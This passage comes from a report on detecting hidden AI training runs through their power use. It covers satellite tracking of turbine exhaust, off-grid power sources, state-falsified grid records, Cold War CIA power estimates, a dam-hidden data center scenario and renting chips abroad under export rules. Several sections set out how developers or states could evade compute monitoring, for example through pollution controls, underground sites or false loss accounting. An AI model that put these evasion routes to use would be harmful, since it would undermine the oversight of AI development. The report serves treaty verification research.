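Researchers also had a chance at Southaven to test whether satellites can detect a private power plant by its exhaust. The satellites' instruments measure nitrogen dioxide, which breaks down within hours, so a new source stands out against the background. Carbon dioxide is a worse tracer because the air everywhere already contains a great deal of it.

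In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans North America every hour during daylight. A single scan was too noisy, so they rotated the scans to align the wind direction and averaged two weeks of them at a time. They also subtracted the pollution that Memphis had produced before the turbines arrived. To correct their estimates, they applied the method to seven power plants that measure their own emissions and found its values too low by a factor of about 1.8.

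Gauld and colleagues first detected a plume in December 2025, when the plant had roughly 500 MW of turbines. They estimated emissions of 530 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, give or take 220. After February 2026 the average was 870 kg an hour. Under their permit, the 41 permanent turbines should emit only about 47 kg an hour, which the researchers say their method could not detect.

A plant of about half a gigawatt without SCR is therefore near the smallest that the method has detected at this site. A 100 MW plant is probably too small to detect. Gauld and colleagues calculate from their measurements an emission rate of 0.93 kg per megawatt-hour for turbines without SCR, twice the estimate by Qiang and colleagues. Even at that rate, a 100 MW plant would emit 93 kg an hour, less than half the random error in a two-week estimate. A 42 MW plant would emit 39 kg an hour, below the level that Gauld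 and colleagues call undetectable.

Pollution controls can hide even a full-size plant from a satellite that measures nitrogen oxides. The permanent Southaven plant will have a capacity of 1.2 GW and emit less than a tenth as much nitrogen oxide as the first plume the satellite detected. A utility's gas plant 1.5 km from the turbines, for example, emits about 20 kg an hour and contributes almost nothing to the satellite signal. A developer who installs SCR to satisfy a regulator also makes the plant much harder to find from orbit, though SCR doesn't hide the fuel deliveries or the hot stacks.

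All of these measurements were of a plant whose location the researchers already knew. Qiang and colleagues also ran a blind search, which is closer to what a monitor would have to do. They searched the contiguous United States for places where nitrogen dioxide was persistently higher than in the previous two years, without using the locations of any sources. For April to July 2026, Southaven ranked first or second in all 52 versions of the search that could rank it, and the only place that ever ranked above it was the site of a Colorado wildfire. For August and September, it ranked first among 227,072 grid cells.

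By then the plant had between 1 and 1.8 GW of turbines, most of them without SCR. When it had less than 0.7 GW, nitrogen dioxide rose only slightly. Qiang and colleagues find that each additional 100 MW without SCR raised the local concentration by about 0.16 × 10^15 molecules per square centimeter. Before the turbines arrived, readings at the site from a different satellite instrument varied by about that much from year to year, so a blind search would be unlikely to detect 100 MW.

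TROPOMI, the other instrument, covers the whole world and showed the same sharp rise in 2026. A monitor could therefore use it to look for uncontrolled gigawatt-scale plants in countries that TEMPO does not cover. The official monitoring stations on the ground would not have helped at Southaven, because the nearest one was 25 km away and had reported no data for 2026 by May.

Satellites are less reliable for estimating a plant's size. Qiang and colleagues calculated emissions from the list of turbines and how often they ran, and got an average of 216 kg an hour for April to July. That is a quarter of the satellite-based figure that Gauld and colleagues give for a similar period. The gas deliveries are compatible with the lower figure, but they show only how much fuel the turbines burned, not how cleanly. A monitor that divided the higher emissions figure by the lower emission rate per megawatt-hour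 would conclude that the plant was producing 1.9 GW, more than all its turbines could generate. Pipeline records would give a much better estimate where a monitor can get them.

### Other ways to power a site

Alternatives to gas leave different evidence. The table gives rough estimates, based on typical equipment, of what each would need to supply 100 MW around the clock.

| Source | Requirement for 100 MW | Main evidence |
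|---|---|---|
| Diesel engines | 150,000 gallons of fuel a day | 16 or 17 tanker trucks a day, exhaust, noise |
| Solar panels with batteries | 400 MW of panels on 8 square kilometers; at least 1.6 GWh of batteries | The panels, which are visible in free satellite images |
| Hydropower | Part of the output of a large dam | The dam, and power missing from the grid |
| Small reactor | One reactor, releasing about 200 MW of waste heat | Licensing, nuclear fuel, guards and specialist staff |

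Nearly every data center has diesel generators for emergencies, so their presence is unremarkable, but running them continuously creates problems with permits and fuel supply. Epoch AI notes that American sites face stricter permitting once they emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach this threshold in a few hours. At 100 MW, it would take a day or two. A hidden operator might ignore the threshold, but would still need trucks to deliver the fuel. Diesel is more plausible at 10 MW, where fewer than two deliveries a day would be enough.

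Solar power needs no fuel and produces no exhaust or noise, but it needs a great deal of land. The panels for a 100 MW site would cover more than twice the area of OpenAI's 1 GW site in Abilene. Solar farms are common, so the panels alone would not suggest a data center, but an analyst might wonder why a farm that size had no power line leading away from it.

A dam provides steady power without fuel deliveries, and the river can carry away the heat from the chips. Few private developers could build one secretly, and diverting power from an existing dam would reduce what it sends to the grid. A state that controls both the dam and the grid's records could hide that reduction more easily.

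Reactors are the most compact source. Scher and Thiergart write that American naval reactors each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and that the country has at least 100 of them. They conclude that secretly setting up a few hundred megawatts for a training run split across sites would be difficult for a state but feasible. One reactor toward the upper end of that range could easily supply a 42 MW run.

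The comparison probably makes the task look too easy. Much of a naval reactor's output turns propellers, so engineers would have to replace the machinery around the reactor to generate more electricity. Only a few countries have such reactors, and rival states watch their fleets closely. Taking a reactor out of service for two years might be as noticeable as building a gas plant. The option still matters for a treaty between nuclear powers, because military reactors are among the sites these states would be least willing to open to inspectors. A private developer has no comparable source yet. An analyst for Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, told Floodlight that nuclear power for data centers was "a decade away".

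### Is an off-grid data center still suspicious?

Many companies now plan to build large data centers with their own power plants, mainly because a grid connection takes years. Such a data center would have been unusual a few years ago. Qiang and colleagues report that the American gas-fired capacity in development to directly power data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 GW. A narrower count by Cleanview, reported in Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम*, lists 59 American data centers with plans to generate their own power. Their total capacity is 90 GW, about half of it in Texas.

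Some of these projects would not connect to the public grid. Chevron has agreed to supply Microsoft with 2.67 GW of gas-fired power in Reeves County, Texas, for 20 years from 2028, and the plant will have no connection to the state's grid. UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas* describes why this is attractive in Texas. Large customers have asked the state's grid operator for 474 GW of connections, more than five times the grid's record demand, and in August 2026 the governor effectively suspended new connections for data centers.

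Much less capacity is already running on private power. Colossus 2 had nearly 1 GW of computing load in July 2026, or about 5% of the 19.6 GW in Epoch AI's survey. Abilene also started on its own gas turbines, and Epoch AI estimates that its finished buildings had a capacity of 618 MW in September. If all of that still ran on private gas, the two sites would account for about 8%. Smaller sites would add to this share. Many of the planned projects may never be built.

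The trend makes private generation a weaker warning sign. A monitor who finds a gas plant beside a data center in Texas can no longer infer that the owner wants to avoid the utility's records, because the owner may not want to wait for a grid connection.

Going off the grid does not necessarily help a developer blend in. The monitor in the earlier example had to search about 2,000 data centers above 10 MW, and its test wrongly flagged 5% of them. If the monitor knew that the hidden site was an off-grid data center in the United States, and all 59 planned ones had been built, it would have only about three false alarms to investigate. A flagged site would then have a 23% chance of being the right one, compared with 0.9% in the wider search.

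A medium-sized run would also be hard to hide among the new off-grid sites. The sites on Cleanview's list have an average planned capacity of 1.5 GW, and developers in Texas need air permits for their power plants. A 42 MW site with no permit and no known customer would have little in common with them. It would look more like a mine, an oil field or a factory, many of which have generated their own power for decades.

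## When the state controls the grid and its data

A government that owns the utility can keep records of power use secret or change them, whereas a company would have to build its own power plant to stay out of a utility's records. This defeats the second premise of the detection argument in its simplest form, because the utility, the regulator and the hidden project all answer to the same authority. A foreign monitor must then rely on information it can steal or observe from outside.

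### Who holds the records in China and the United States

The Chinese state owns most of the country's power system. State Grid, which belongs to the central government, supplies more than a billion people, and a second state company, China Southern Power Grid, serves five southern provinces. State-owned companies also run most of the large power plants. The government publishes electricity totals for the country and its provinces, but not the load of individual sites. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts the export of data that officials classify as important. It also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without permission. An engineer who passed a substation's records to a foreign monitor would risk prosecution for espionage.

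The state also plans much of the country's computing. In 2022 it approved eight national computing hubs, several in western regions with cheap electricity. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a National Integrated Computing Network that will pool capacity from public and private data centers. A monitor can tell from the hubs where much of China's computing is, but a hidden site inside one would be surrounded by many ordinary data centers.

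The United States publishes much more. Anyone can look up how much electricity a large power plant generated in a given month. But utilities generally keep individual customers' use confidential, and federal law exempts sensitive information about the grid and military infrastructure from public records requests. In 2014 the National Security Agency opposed releasing water records for its data center in Bluffdale, Utah, because an outsider could use them to work out the center's computing power. A state committee ordered the release anyway.

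Unlike the Chinese government, the American government would find it hard to falsify grid records on a large scale, because the country has about 3,000 utilities, many of them private, and state officials and courts can overrule attempts at secrecy. The government could still hide a single load on a military base, and a Chinese monitor would have little chance of getting that base's electricity bill.

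### What a false record has to match

Electricity records are harder to falsify than most statistics, because supply and use have to balance at every moment. For any part of a grid:

generation + imports = recorded use + exports + losses + unrecorded use

A state that deletes a customer from its records has to account for the missing electricity somewhere else. It can overstate the losses in the wires, attribute the electricity to another customer or understate generation.

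Hiding a training run in reported grid losses is easier over a larger area. If a province uses 40 GW on average and loses another 5%, or 2 GW, in its wires, counting a hidden 42 MW run as losses would raise the loss rate only to 5.1%. In a county that uses 200 MW and also loses 5%, it would raise the rate to an implausible 26%. A state can avoid this problem by publishing only provincial totals.

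National totals are even less useful. China uses about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of roughly 1,140 GW, so a 1% error is equivalent to eleven 1 GW data centers. Economists could use national electricity data to question China's growth figures because they were looking for a discrepancy across the whole economy, but one training run is far too small to find this way.

A government that falsifies its grid records also has to keep accurate ones, because the engineers who balance the grid will schedule too little generation if they don't know the real load, including the hidden site's. The people who work with the accurate records know that the published ones are wrong.

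### Stolen data and hidden sensors

Wasil and colleagues distinguish passive energy monitoring, which uses grid data obtained by spies, from active monitoring, which uses devices to measure activity on the grid.

Passive monitoring could be very informative if spies obtained the true records, which would show the load at each substation and how it had changed over the years. Stealing the false set would be worse than having no data, because it would lead the monitor to believe there was nothing to find. Even the true set would omit a site that generates its own power off the grid. A government with good stolen data may be unable to show it to other countries without exposing its source.

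Active monitoring doesn't require the state to be honest, but the sensors must be close to the load. A sensor plugged into any wall socket, even one in an embassy, can measure the grid's frequency, which falls slightly when demand exceeds supply. But the frequency is nearly the same across the whole connected grid, and on a grid the size of the one in the eastern United States, it takes a change of very roughly 2,500 MW to shift it by 0.1 hertz. Switching on a 42 MW site would shift it by less than 0.002 hertz, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

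A sensor near a transmission line can do much better, because the magnetic field around the line depends on the current in it. But an agent has to place the sensor next to the right line in a hostile country, so the monitor must already suspect a particular site. Active monitoring is therefore better for measuring a suspected site than for finding an unknown one.

### What a monitor can see from outside

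Power lines and substations are hard to hide from satellites. A high-voltage line through a forest needs a cleared strip that stays visible while the line is in use, and an analyst can follow it to identify what it supplies. But the equipment shows only how much power a site could receive, not how much it uses, and a site beside a power plant needs only a very short line.

Nighttime satellite images are less useful. Economists use night lights as a rough measure of economic activity, but the images show outdoor lighting, not power use, and a data center needs little more outdoor lighting than a warehouse. The images might reveal floodlights on a remote building site or new housing for its workers. Thermal images show heat from the load itself, with the limits described earlier.

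Trade records might show chips entering the country. But Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That many H100s, at the median, would draw about 860 MW. Indictments and news reports account for only about 300,000 of the smuggled total. A state could therefore acquire enough chips for a very large hidden site without leaving a complete trail in trade records. Chips made inside China don't cross a border, and Wasil and colleagues list domestic production and older chips as ways to evade customs checks.

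Human sources can reveal what the other methods miss, including a site's purpose. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying and protecting whistleblowers, but warn that a determined state could stop its employees from contacting a monitor. Regular in-person interviews would help if the state allowed them. A treaty could also make satellites more useful by prohibiting states from interfering with each other's monitoring, and Wasil and colleagues point to the START nuclear arms treaties as a model for such rules.

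### How the CIA measured a Soviet enrichment plant

Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem during the Cold War. In *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), Lowenhaupt, an officer in the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves estimated the power supply of Soviet atomic plants in the Urals.

The CIA already knew of three sites. Kyshtym made plutonium, Verkh Neyvinsk enriched uranium, and the purpose of a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura was unknown. Power use mattered because an enrichment plant's output is proportional to it. But the Soviet Union treated electricity in the Urals as classified, and a censor checked everything published about it.

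In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. It showed the control room of the Urals grid, with a large diagram of power plants, lines and substations on the wall. Someone had taped over the names and meters, and the edges of the diagram were missing. Reeves had once worked in a similar control room in Boston, but he didn't know what the Soviet symbols meant.

He began with a hydroelectric station near Perm, which he recognized because a Soviet trade journal had shown how its transmission lines connected. The Soviet press had also reported that two of these lines ran to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the east. These connections let him identify several other plants and substations on the diagram. He checked his reading by counting generators at two plants. The diagram showed five at one and eight at the other, the same numbers a British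 delegation had seen.

Other evidence filled in the missing parts. Photographs from spy balloons showed where lines cut through the forest. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first high-voltage line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles, but when Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad, he reached Verkh Neyvinsk, not Sverdlovsk. He remembered using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 from returning prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

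By April 1959 he had estimates for all three sites:

| Site | Estimated power supply | What the site did |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15% | Enriched uranium |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW, plus or minus 30% | Made plutonium |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Unknown at the time |

That July a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura. Detailed study of the images showed that Reeves's estimate for the enrichment plant was only about 10% too high.

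Secrecy about the grid therefore didn't prevent an accurate estimate. But the CIA already knew about the plant whose power use Reeves was estimating. At Nizhnyaya Tura he could estimate the load but not explain it, and only the U-2 images showed that the site made and stored nuclear weapons. Even at Verkh Neyvinsk, his estimate was off by about 90 MW, about twice what a 42 MW training run draws.

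The estimate also came late. According to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal, construction of the closed city at Verkh Neyvinsk, now called Novouralsk, began in 1946–47. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA account, an officer recalls proposing a flight over the Urals in 1949, but the Secretary of State refused. Reeves later needed about five months to interpret the photograph and work out its implications. A developer could finish a 90-day training run in that time.

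### How the CIA found other atomic sites

The Soviet Union built its ten closed nuclear cities deep inside the country, in dense forest, and left them off maps. The CIA found them partly through electricity. Gresham writes that Lowenhaupt looked for areas where new hydroelectric dams produced more power than their surroundings needed. But the CIA usually needed other evidence to confirm a site. Immigrants described large facilities under construction near Tomsk, and the CIA got its final proof when it found contamination on a fur hat that belonged to one of the immigrants.

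People who had worked in the Soviet program were another source. The National Security Archive has published CIA reports based entirely on interviews that American and British intelligence conducted in 1954 and 1955 with German scientists and technicians who had returned home. Soviet announcements sometimes helped too. In *Somewhere in Siberia*, Lowenhaupt recalls that the 1958 announcement of a new atomic power station was key to understanding how the country produced plutonium for weapons.

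### Why AI training is harder to measure than enrichment was

Electricity use is a rougher guide to AI training compute than it was to Soviet uranium enrichment, although both activities use a lot of power around the clock and more power means more output. The Soviet plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and needs an enormous amount of power. Analysts knew from American plants how much enrichment a given load could support. With AI training, a foreign monitor can't tell from a power line what chips a site has or what they are being used for.

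Uranium enrichment also used a larger share of the surrounding electricity supply than a 42 MW training run would. A later CIA study estimated that the Urals had about 6,500 MW of generating capacity, so the plant at Verkh Neyvinsk would have used about 15% of that capacity. The training run would use about 0.004% of China's electricity while it lasted.

Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later by swabbing a wall. Training a model leaves no residue that a monitor could detect outside the building, and the finished weights fit on a few disks.

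Later enrichment plants used gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it and need about one-fiftieth as much electricity as diffusion for the same output. With centrifuges, the plant at Verkh Neyvinsk could have done the same work on less than 20 MW. If the performance per watt of AI chips keeps improving by 1.6 times a year, the power needed for a given amount of computation will also fall fiftyfold in a little over eight years.

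In November 2010, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex that satellites had watched for decades. The building was in plain view, but outsiders learned what was in it because North Korea chose to show them. The state controlled the grid, and even at 300 watts each, the centrifuges would have drawn only 0.6 MW.

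### Underground and military sites

A government can also hide a site in places where a private developer can't build. The Soviet Union put plutonium reactors inside a mountain at Zheleznogorsk, one of the ten closed cities. An underground data center would need much less space than those reactors did. At the density of the compact 10 MW site described earlier, a 42 MW site would need about 8,400 square meters of floor. If the halls were 6 meters high, building it would mean excavating around 50,000 cubic meters of rock. Digging a medium-sized road tunnel removes several times as much.

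Putting a site underground hides its buildings but doesn't remove the heat. Cooling a 42 MW site with water that warms by 10°C takes about a cubic meter of water every second. The operator needs a source for that water and a place to discharge it, or else cooling towers and vents on the surface. Trucks also have to carry away the excavated rock, and the tunnel entrances remain visible. A monitor may therefore know that a state has built something underground without knowing what it is.

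The monitor knows that a military base exists, but the base has an ordinary reason for fences, guards, backup generators and a large power supply. Governments rarely let foreigners inspect their bases, so an unexplained load there is less likely to lead to an inspection than the same load at an industrial park. The government also controls the records, whether the base is on the public grid or has its own power plant.

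### A hidden data center under a dam

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, contains the most detailed published scenario of a state-run hidden project. It describes a 2029 agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development and open their research to each other. The plan is a recommendation, and only its consequences are meant as predictions.

In one branch, China cheats by building a hidden data center under a hydroelectric dam. When the agreement begins, it diverts about 500,000 H100-equivalents to the project. These would draw about 650 MW if they were all H100s, or about 160 MW if the chips were three years newer.

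A dam provides steady power and cooling, and it also helps hide the project. The electricity can go straight from the generators to the chips without passing through a utility's meters, and building the dam can explain the excavation. Wasil and colleagues list underground construction and pumping heat into a large body of water as ways to avoid detection by satellite.

A monitor could try to detect the missing electricity. The power a dam generates, in kilowatts, is:

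power = 9.81 × water flow × height of the drop × efficiency

A dam's power output depends on how much water flows through it and how far the water falls. Satellites can measure the reservoir's level, and an analyst can estimate the river's flow. If the dam is generating more power than its transmission lines carry away, the difference must be used nearby.

This is more likely to work at a large dam. Suppose a dam generates 5 GW, the hidden site takes 650 MW, and the remaining 4.35 GW goes to the grid. If the monitor's estimates of generation and exports are each typically off by 10%, the difference between them is typically off by about 660 MW, which is as much as the hidden load. At a dam that generates 1 GW, the typical error would be only about 110 MW, and the same load would stand out. The heat would be even harder to detect at the larger dam. With a drop of 200 meters, the dam would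 release about 2,800 cubic meters of water a second, and 650 MW of heat would warm that water by only 0.06°C once it had mixed.

The location could expose the project. Lowenhaupt's search for Soviet atomic plants included dams with surplus power, so a monitor would probably check China's large dams early. Informants could expose the project too. The scenario's team is very confident that by 2040 better lie detectors and new ways of verifying AI work would rule out a hidden project. It is less sure about detection without them, but still thinks a monitor would very likely discover a project of this size.

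### Why the scenario expects the project to fail

The main reason is that the project has too little compute, about 0.25% of the 200 million H100-equivalents that the scenario assumes will exist at the start of 2029. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a Chinese project with 1.5% of the country's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox also report that a hidden project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

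The project counts as a failure here if it doesn't overtake everyone else, but it could still easily break a compute limit. At 40% utilization, 500,000 H100s complete 10^26 FLOP in about six days and 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour and a half. If a treaty banned runs of these sizes, the hidden data center would finish one long before a monitor could analyze the dam's power output.

Several critics doubt that a lack of compute would hold the project back. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argues that researchers may discover a training method efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case half a million chips would be more than enough. A defender replies that the plan includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The team also prefers to make open AI more capable by adding compute, partly because a hidden project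 can't copy a data center the way it can copy a published method.

Another commenter imagines the American and Chinese governments both learning of such a method but keeping it from the public. Each could then run powerful AI secretly, and neither could be sure that the other wasn't. Grid data would not reveal these systems if the necessary hardware fitted into a few ordinary buildings.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. He notes that the scenario's authors individually give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. This weakens the argument from slow progress. If the hidden project needs more than a decade, inspectors have almost an even chance of losing much of their access before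 it finishes. But a collapse would probably also restart the open race, leaving the hidden data center to compete with far larger ones.

Some commenters think the danger is overstated, because governments frightened enough to sign such an agreement might not want a hidden project. One commenter puts the chance that spies would uncover a hidden project at over 70%. That risk might deter a government that expected severe retaliation, but the monitor would still have up to a 30% chance of missing the project.

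## Moving the run to another country

A developer whose own government would not hide a training run can look for a country where fewer people will ask about it. The second premise of the detection argument is that someone other than the operator can observe the load. Moving the run abroad challenges that premise because the local utility answers to a different government.

Distance is not a major obstacle to training abroad. According to Epoch AI, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that location matters far less for training than for answering users' requests.

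### Three kinds of host

The host country may be outside the agreement that the run would breach. The run is then legal there, and the host has no reason to conceal it. A monitor may find the site easily but have no right to inspect it or shut it down. Scher and colleagues think a halt agreed only by the United States and China, without global enforcement, would last until the next closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. They propose offering other states security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for joining. States that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans, and finally whatever other means would disrupt the project.

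A host may also have joined the agreement but monitor its own territory badly. Its utility has the electricity records, but no official compares them with chip imports or asks who uses the computers. This host has little to lose by helping, so a specific request from the monitor may be enough to get its help, but it is hard for the monitor to know which country to ask.

Third, the host country may know about the run and protect it, perhaps in return for money or a copy of the model. It can use all the methods available to a state that controls its own grid, including false records and military sites. But because the project belongs to someone else, the host may stop protecting it if doing so becomes too expensive or risky.

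### Which rules follow the developer abroad

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, regardless of where the company is based or where it trained the model. A developer who trains in Malaysia and sells in Germany has the same duties as one who trains in France. It can avoid those duties by keeping the model off the EU market, but not by training it abroad. Training abroad does make the run easier to conceal, because the European Commission can demand documents from the developer but can't order a Malaysian utility to hand over its records.

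American export controls limit where advanced AI chips can be sent. Until November 2026, suppliers needed a US license to send them to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list. The bureau cited a high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the transactions meet certain reporting requirements.

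The new rule also requires suppliers to get a license if they know that a data center abroad gives companies from the embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed this limit.

| Rule | What it follows | Effect of training abroad |
|---|---|---|
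| EU AI Act | The market where the developer offers the model | Same duties if the developer offers the model in the EU |
| SB 53 | The developer | The definition of a developer doesn't depend on where the chips are, but California may find the law hard to enforce abroad |
| US chip licenses | The chips and their destination | Suppliers need a license for about 45 countries |
| US remote access rule | The chips and the customer's headquarters | Suppliers need a license above about 758 H100s |
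| Draft treaty | The governments that join | No duty in a country that stays out |

The export rules restrict who gets computing power, not the size of the model they train with it. An American company could ship 32,000 H100s to its own subsidiary in Malaysia and train a 10^26 FLOP model there without breaking the rules, provided it met the reporting requirements. The American government would know where the chips had gone, but California and the European Commission might not.

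### Will any country with spare power do?

A 42 MW run needs little power by national standards, and dozens of countries could supply it, but larger sites have fewer options. The table compares two larger loads with the peak demand of seven grids, using rounded figures for recent years.

| Grid | Peak demand | 100 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,500 GW | 0.007% | 0.07% |
| Texas | 85 GW | 0.1% | 1.2% |
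| Peninsular Malaysia | 20 GW | 0.5% | 5% |
| Singapore | 8 GW | 1.3% | 13% |
| Ireland | 6 GW | 1.7% | 17% |
| Iceland | 2.4 GW | 4% | 42% |
| Malta | 0.65 GW | 15% | 154% |

A 1 GW site in Iceland would be conspicuous even if the country had no rules on AI. Someone would have to build new power plants for it, which takes years and involves lenders, contractors and planning officials. The grid operator would have to prepare for the site disconnecting unexpectedly, since suddenly losing such a huge share of demand could black out the country. Households might notice higher prices or shortages. The load would also show up in national statistics. Ireland's statistics office, for example, publishes the share of metered electricity that data centers use, which was 22% in 2024.

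A 100 MW site is easier to explain. Iceland's three aluminium smelters together use more than half of its electricity, so a load of this size would not be unusual in itself. But the country has only a few such customers, and people in its power industry know all of them.

Remote sensors are also more useful on a small isolated grid. On the eastern American grid, a 42 MW load is too small to affect the frequency noticeably. Iceland's grid is more than 200 times smaller. If it responded in proportion to its size, suddenly switching on 100 MW would shift the frequency by several tenths of a hertz, which a sensor in an embassy could easily measure. Training can cause such shifts repeatedly. Meta reported that its Llama 3 run could instantly change a data center's power draw by tens of megawatts when thousands of chips paused or resumed together. But an operator can smooth out these changes with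 batteries, and the sensor would not show where the load was.

The largest loads fit in very few countries. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW altogether by late 2027. It compares the upper figure, and the 3.3 GW planned for Microsoft's Fairwater site, with how much power several countries generate on average:

| Country | 30 GW | 3.3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5% | 0.25% |
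| United States | 5% | 0.5% |
| Japan | 25% | 2.5% |
| France | 50% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 9% |

Epoch AI says that supplying 3.3 GW to one small region would be difficult even where that seems a manageable share of the country's power. So a developer who needs several gigawatts would find the most power capacity in the United States and China, the two countries that would lead the draft treaty. A developer who needs 42 MW could choose from far more countries, but a country with spare power would still have to get the chips.

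### American chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates has plenty of energy and money, but its AI chips come from the United States. The main local buyers are G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, and its cloud division Core42. In July 2026 the US government let both of them, and eight American companies operating there, import advanced chips without a license. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) lists Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon and xAI among the eight. Other buyers still need a license.

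G42 and Core42 lose this status on April 6, 2027 unless they become American companies or the US government renews its approval. The rule doesn't define what becoming an American company means. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition before (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026).

Under these terms, the American government has a good idea of who has the chips and can cut off the supply. Other monitors, such as a European regulator or a treaty body, get much less from them and would have to rely on company announcements and satellite images. At Khazna's site in Ajman, described earlier, the announcements ran ahead of the construction. The Federation of American Scientists points out that substations in hot, dry countries such as the UAE may be indoors. An analyst there could lack one of the main clues that distinguish a data center from a warehouse.

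US export terms also depend on factors other than the risk that the chips will be misused. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the Commerce Department justified the looser controls partly by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its investment in the United States. A monitor therefore can't assume that Washington would press a valued ally about a suspicious data center.

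### What Malaysia knows about its data centers

Malaysia is the closest current example of a host with weak monitoring. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). By November 2026, 55 of 117 approved projects were operating.

That month the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He explained that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and later sent them abroad, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

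Electricity records could help expose this because the load would be too low. If a company has declared 10,000 H100s, the site should draw about 13 MW when they are all busy. A site that never draws more than 3 MW may no longer have most of its chips. This evidence is weak, however, because the chips might just be idle. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that variation in chips' actual power draw and a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan.

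According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, and the duty to declare chips would cover only those under American export controls. A hidden run on Chinese chips would not appear in the chip declarations, though its electricity use might.

The trade ministry also had no details of the data centers' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that operators had never been required to disclose such information and that most were bound by confidentiality agreements. Some operators may not know who is using the computers in their buildings, because in a colocation data center the owner provides the building, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own computers and may sell access to others.

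### Renting chips across a border

A developer who rents chips abroad never becomes an electricity customer. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) describes a possible case in the Malaysian state of Johor, reported by The New York Times. A company called Speedmatrix allegedly ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If so, the building's electricity records would lead a monitor to YTL. The monitor would then have to learn from YTL that the tenant was Speedmatrix, and from Speedmatrix that the user was Alibaba. Speedmatrix's parent company, Megaspeed, says it takes its obligations under American export controls "extremely seriously".

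Such arrangements were widely thought to be legal. According to National Law Review, Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent them in other countries. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security now says that some of these rentals have broken its rules since 2023, particularly where a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power.

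A customer can complete a large training run with only part of a site. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. If a provider gave one Chinese customer 49% of a 100 MW site full of H100s, that customer could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 77 days.

The November rule sets a much lower limit, equivalent to just under 758 H100s. That many chips draw about 1 MW and complete about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is more than twice the draft treaty's limit on training but only a fortieth of California's threshold. Existing data centers that provide more computing power than the rule's limit to companies from the embargoed countries have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after it has received the chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final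 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The rule relies on customer checks rather than electricity use to enforce the limit. A chip supplier has to find out who the data center's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the operator won't say, the law presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company.

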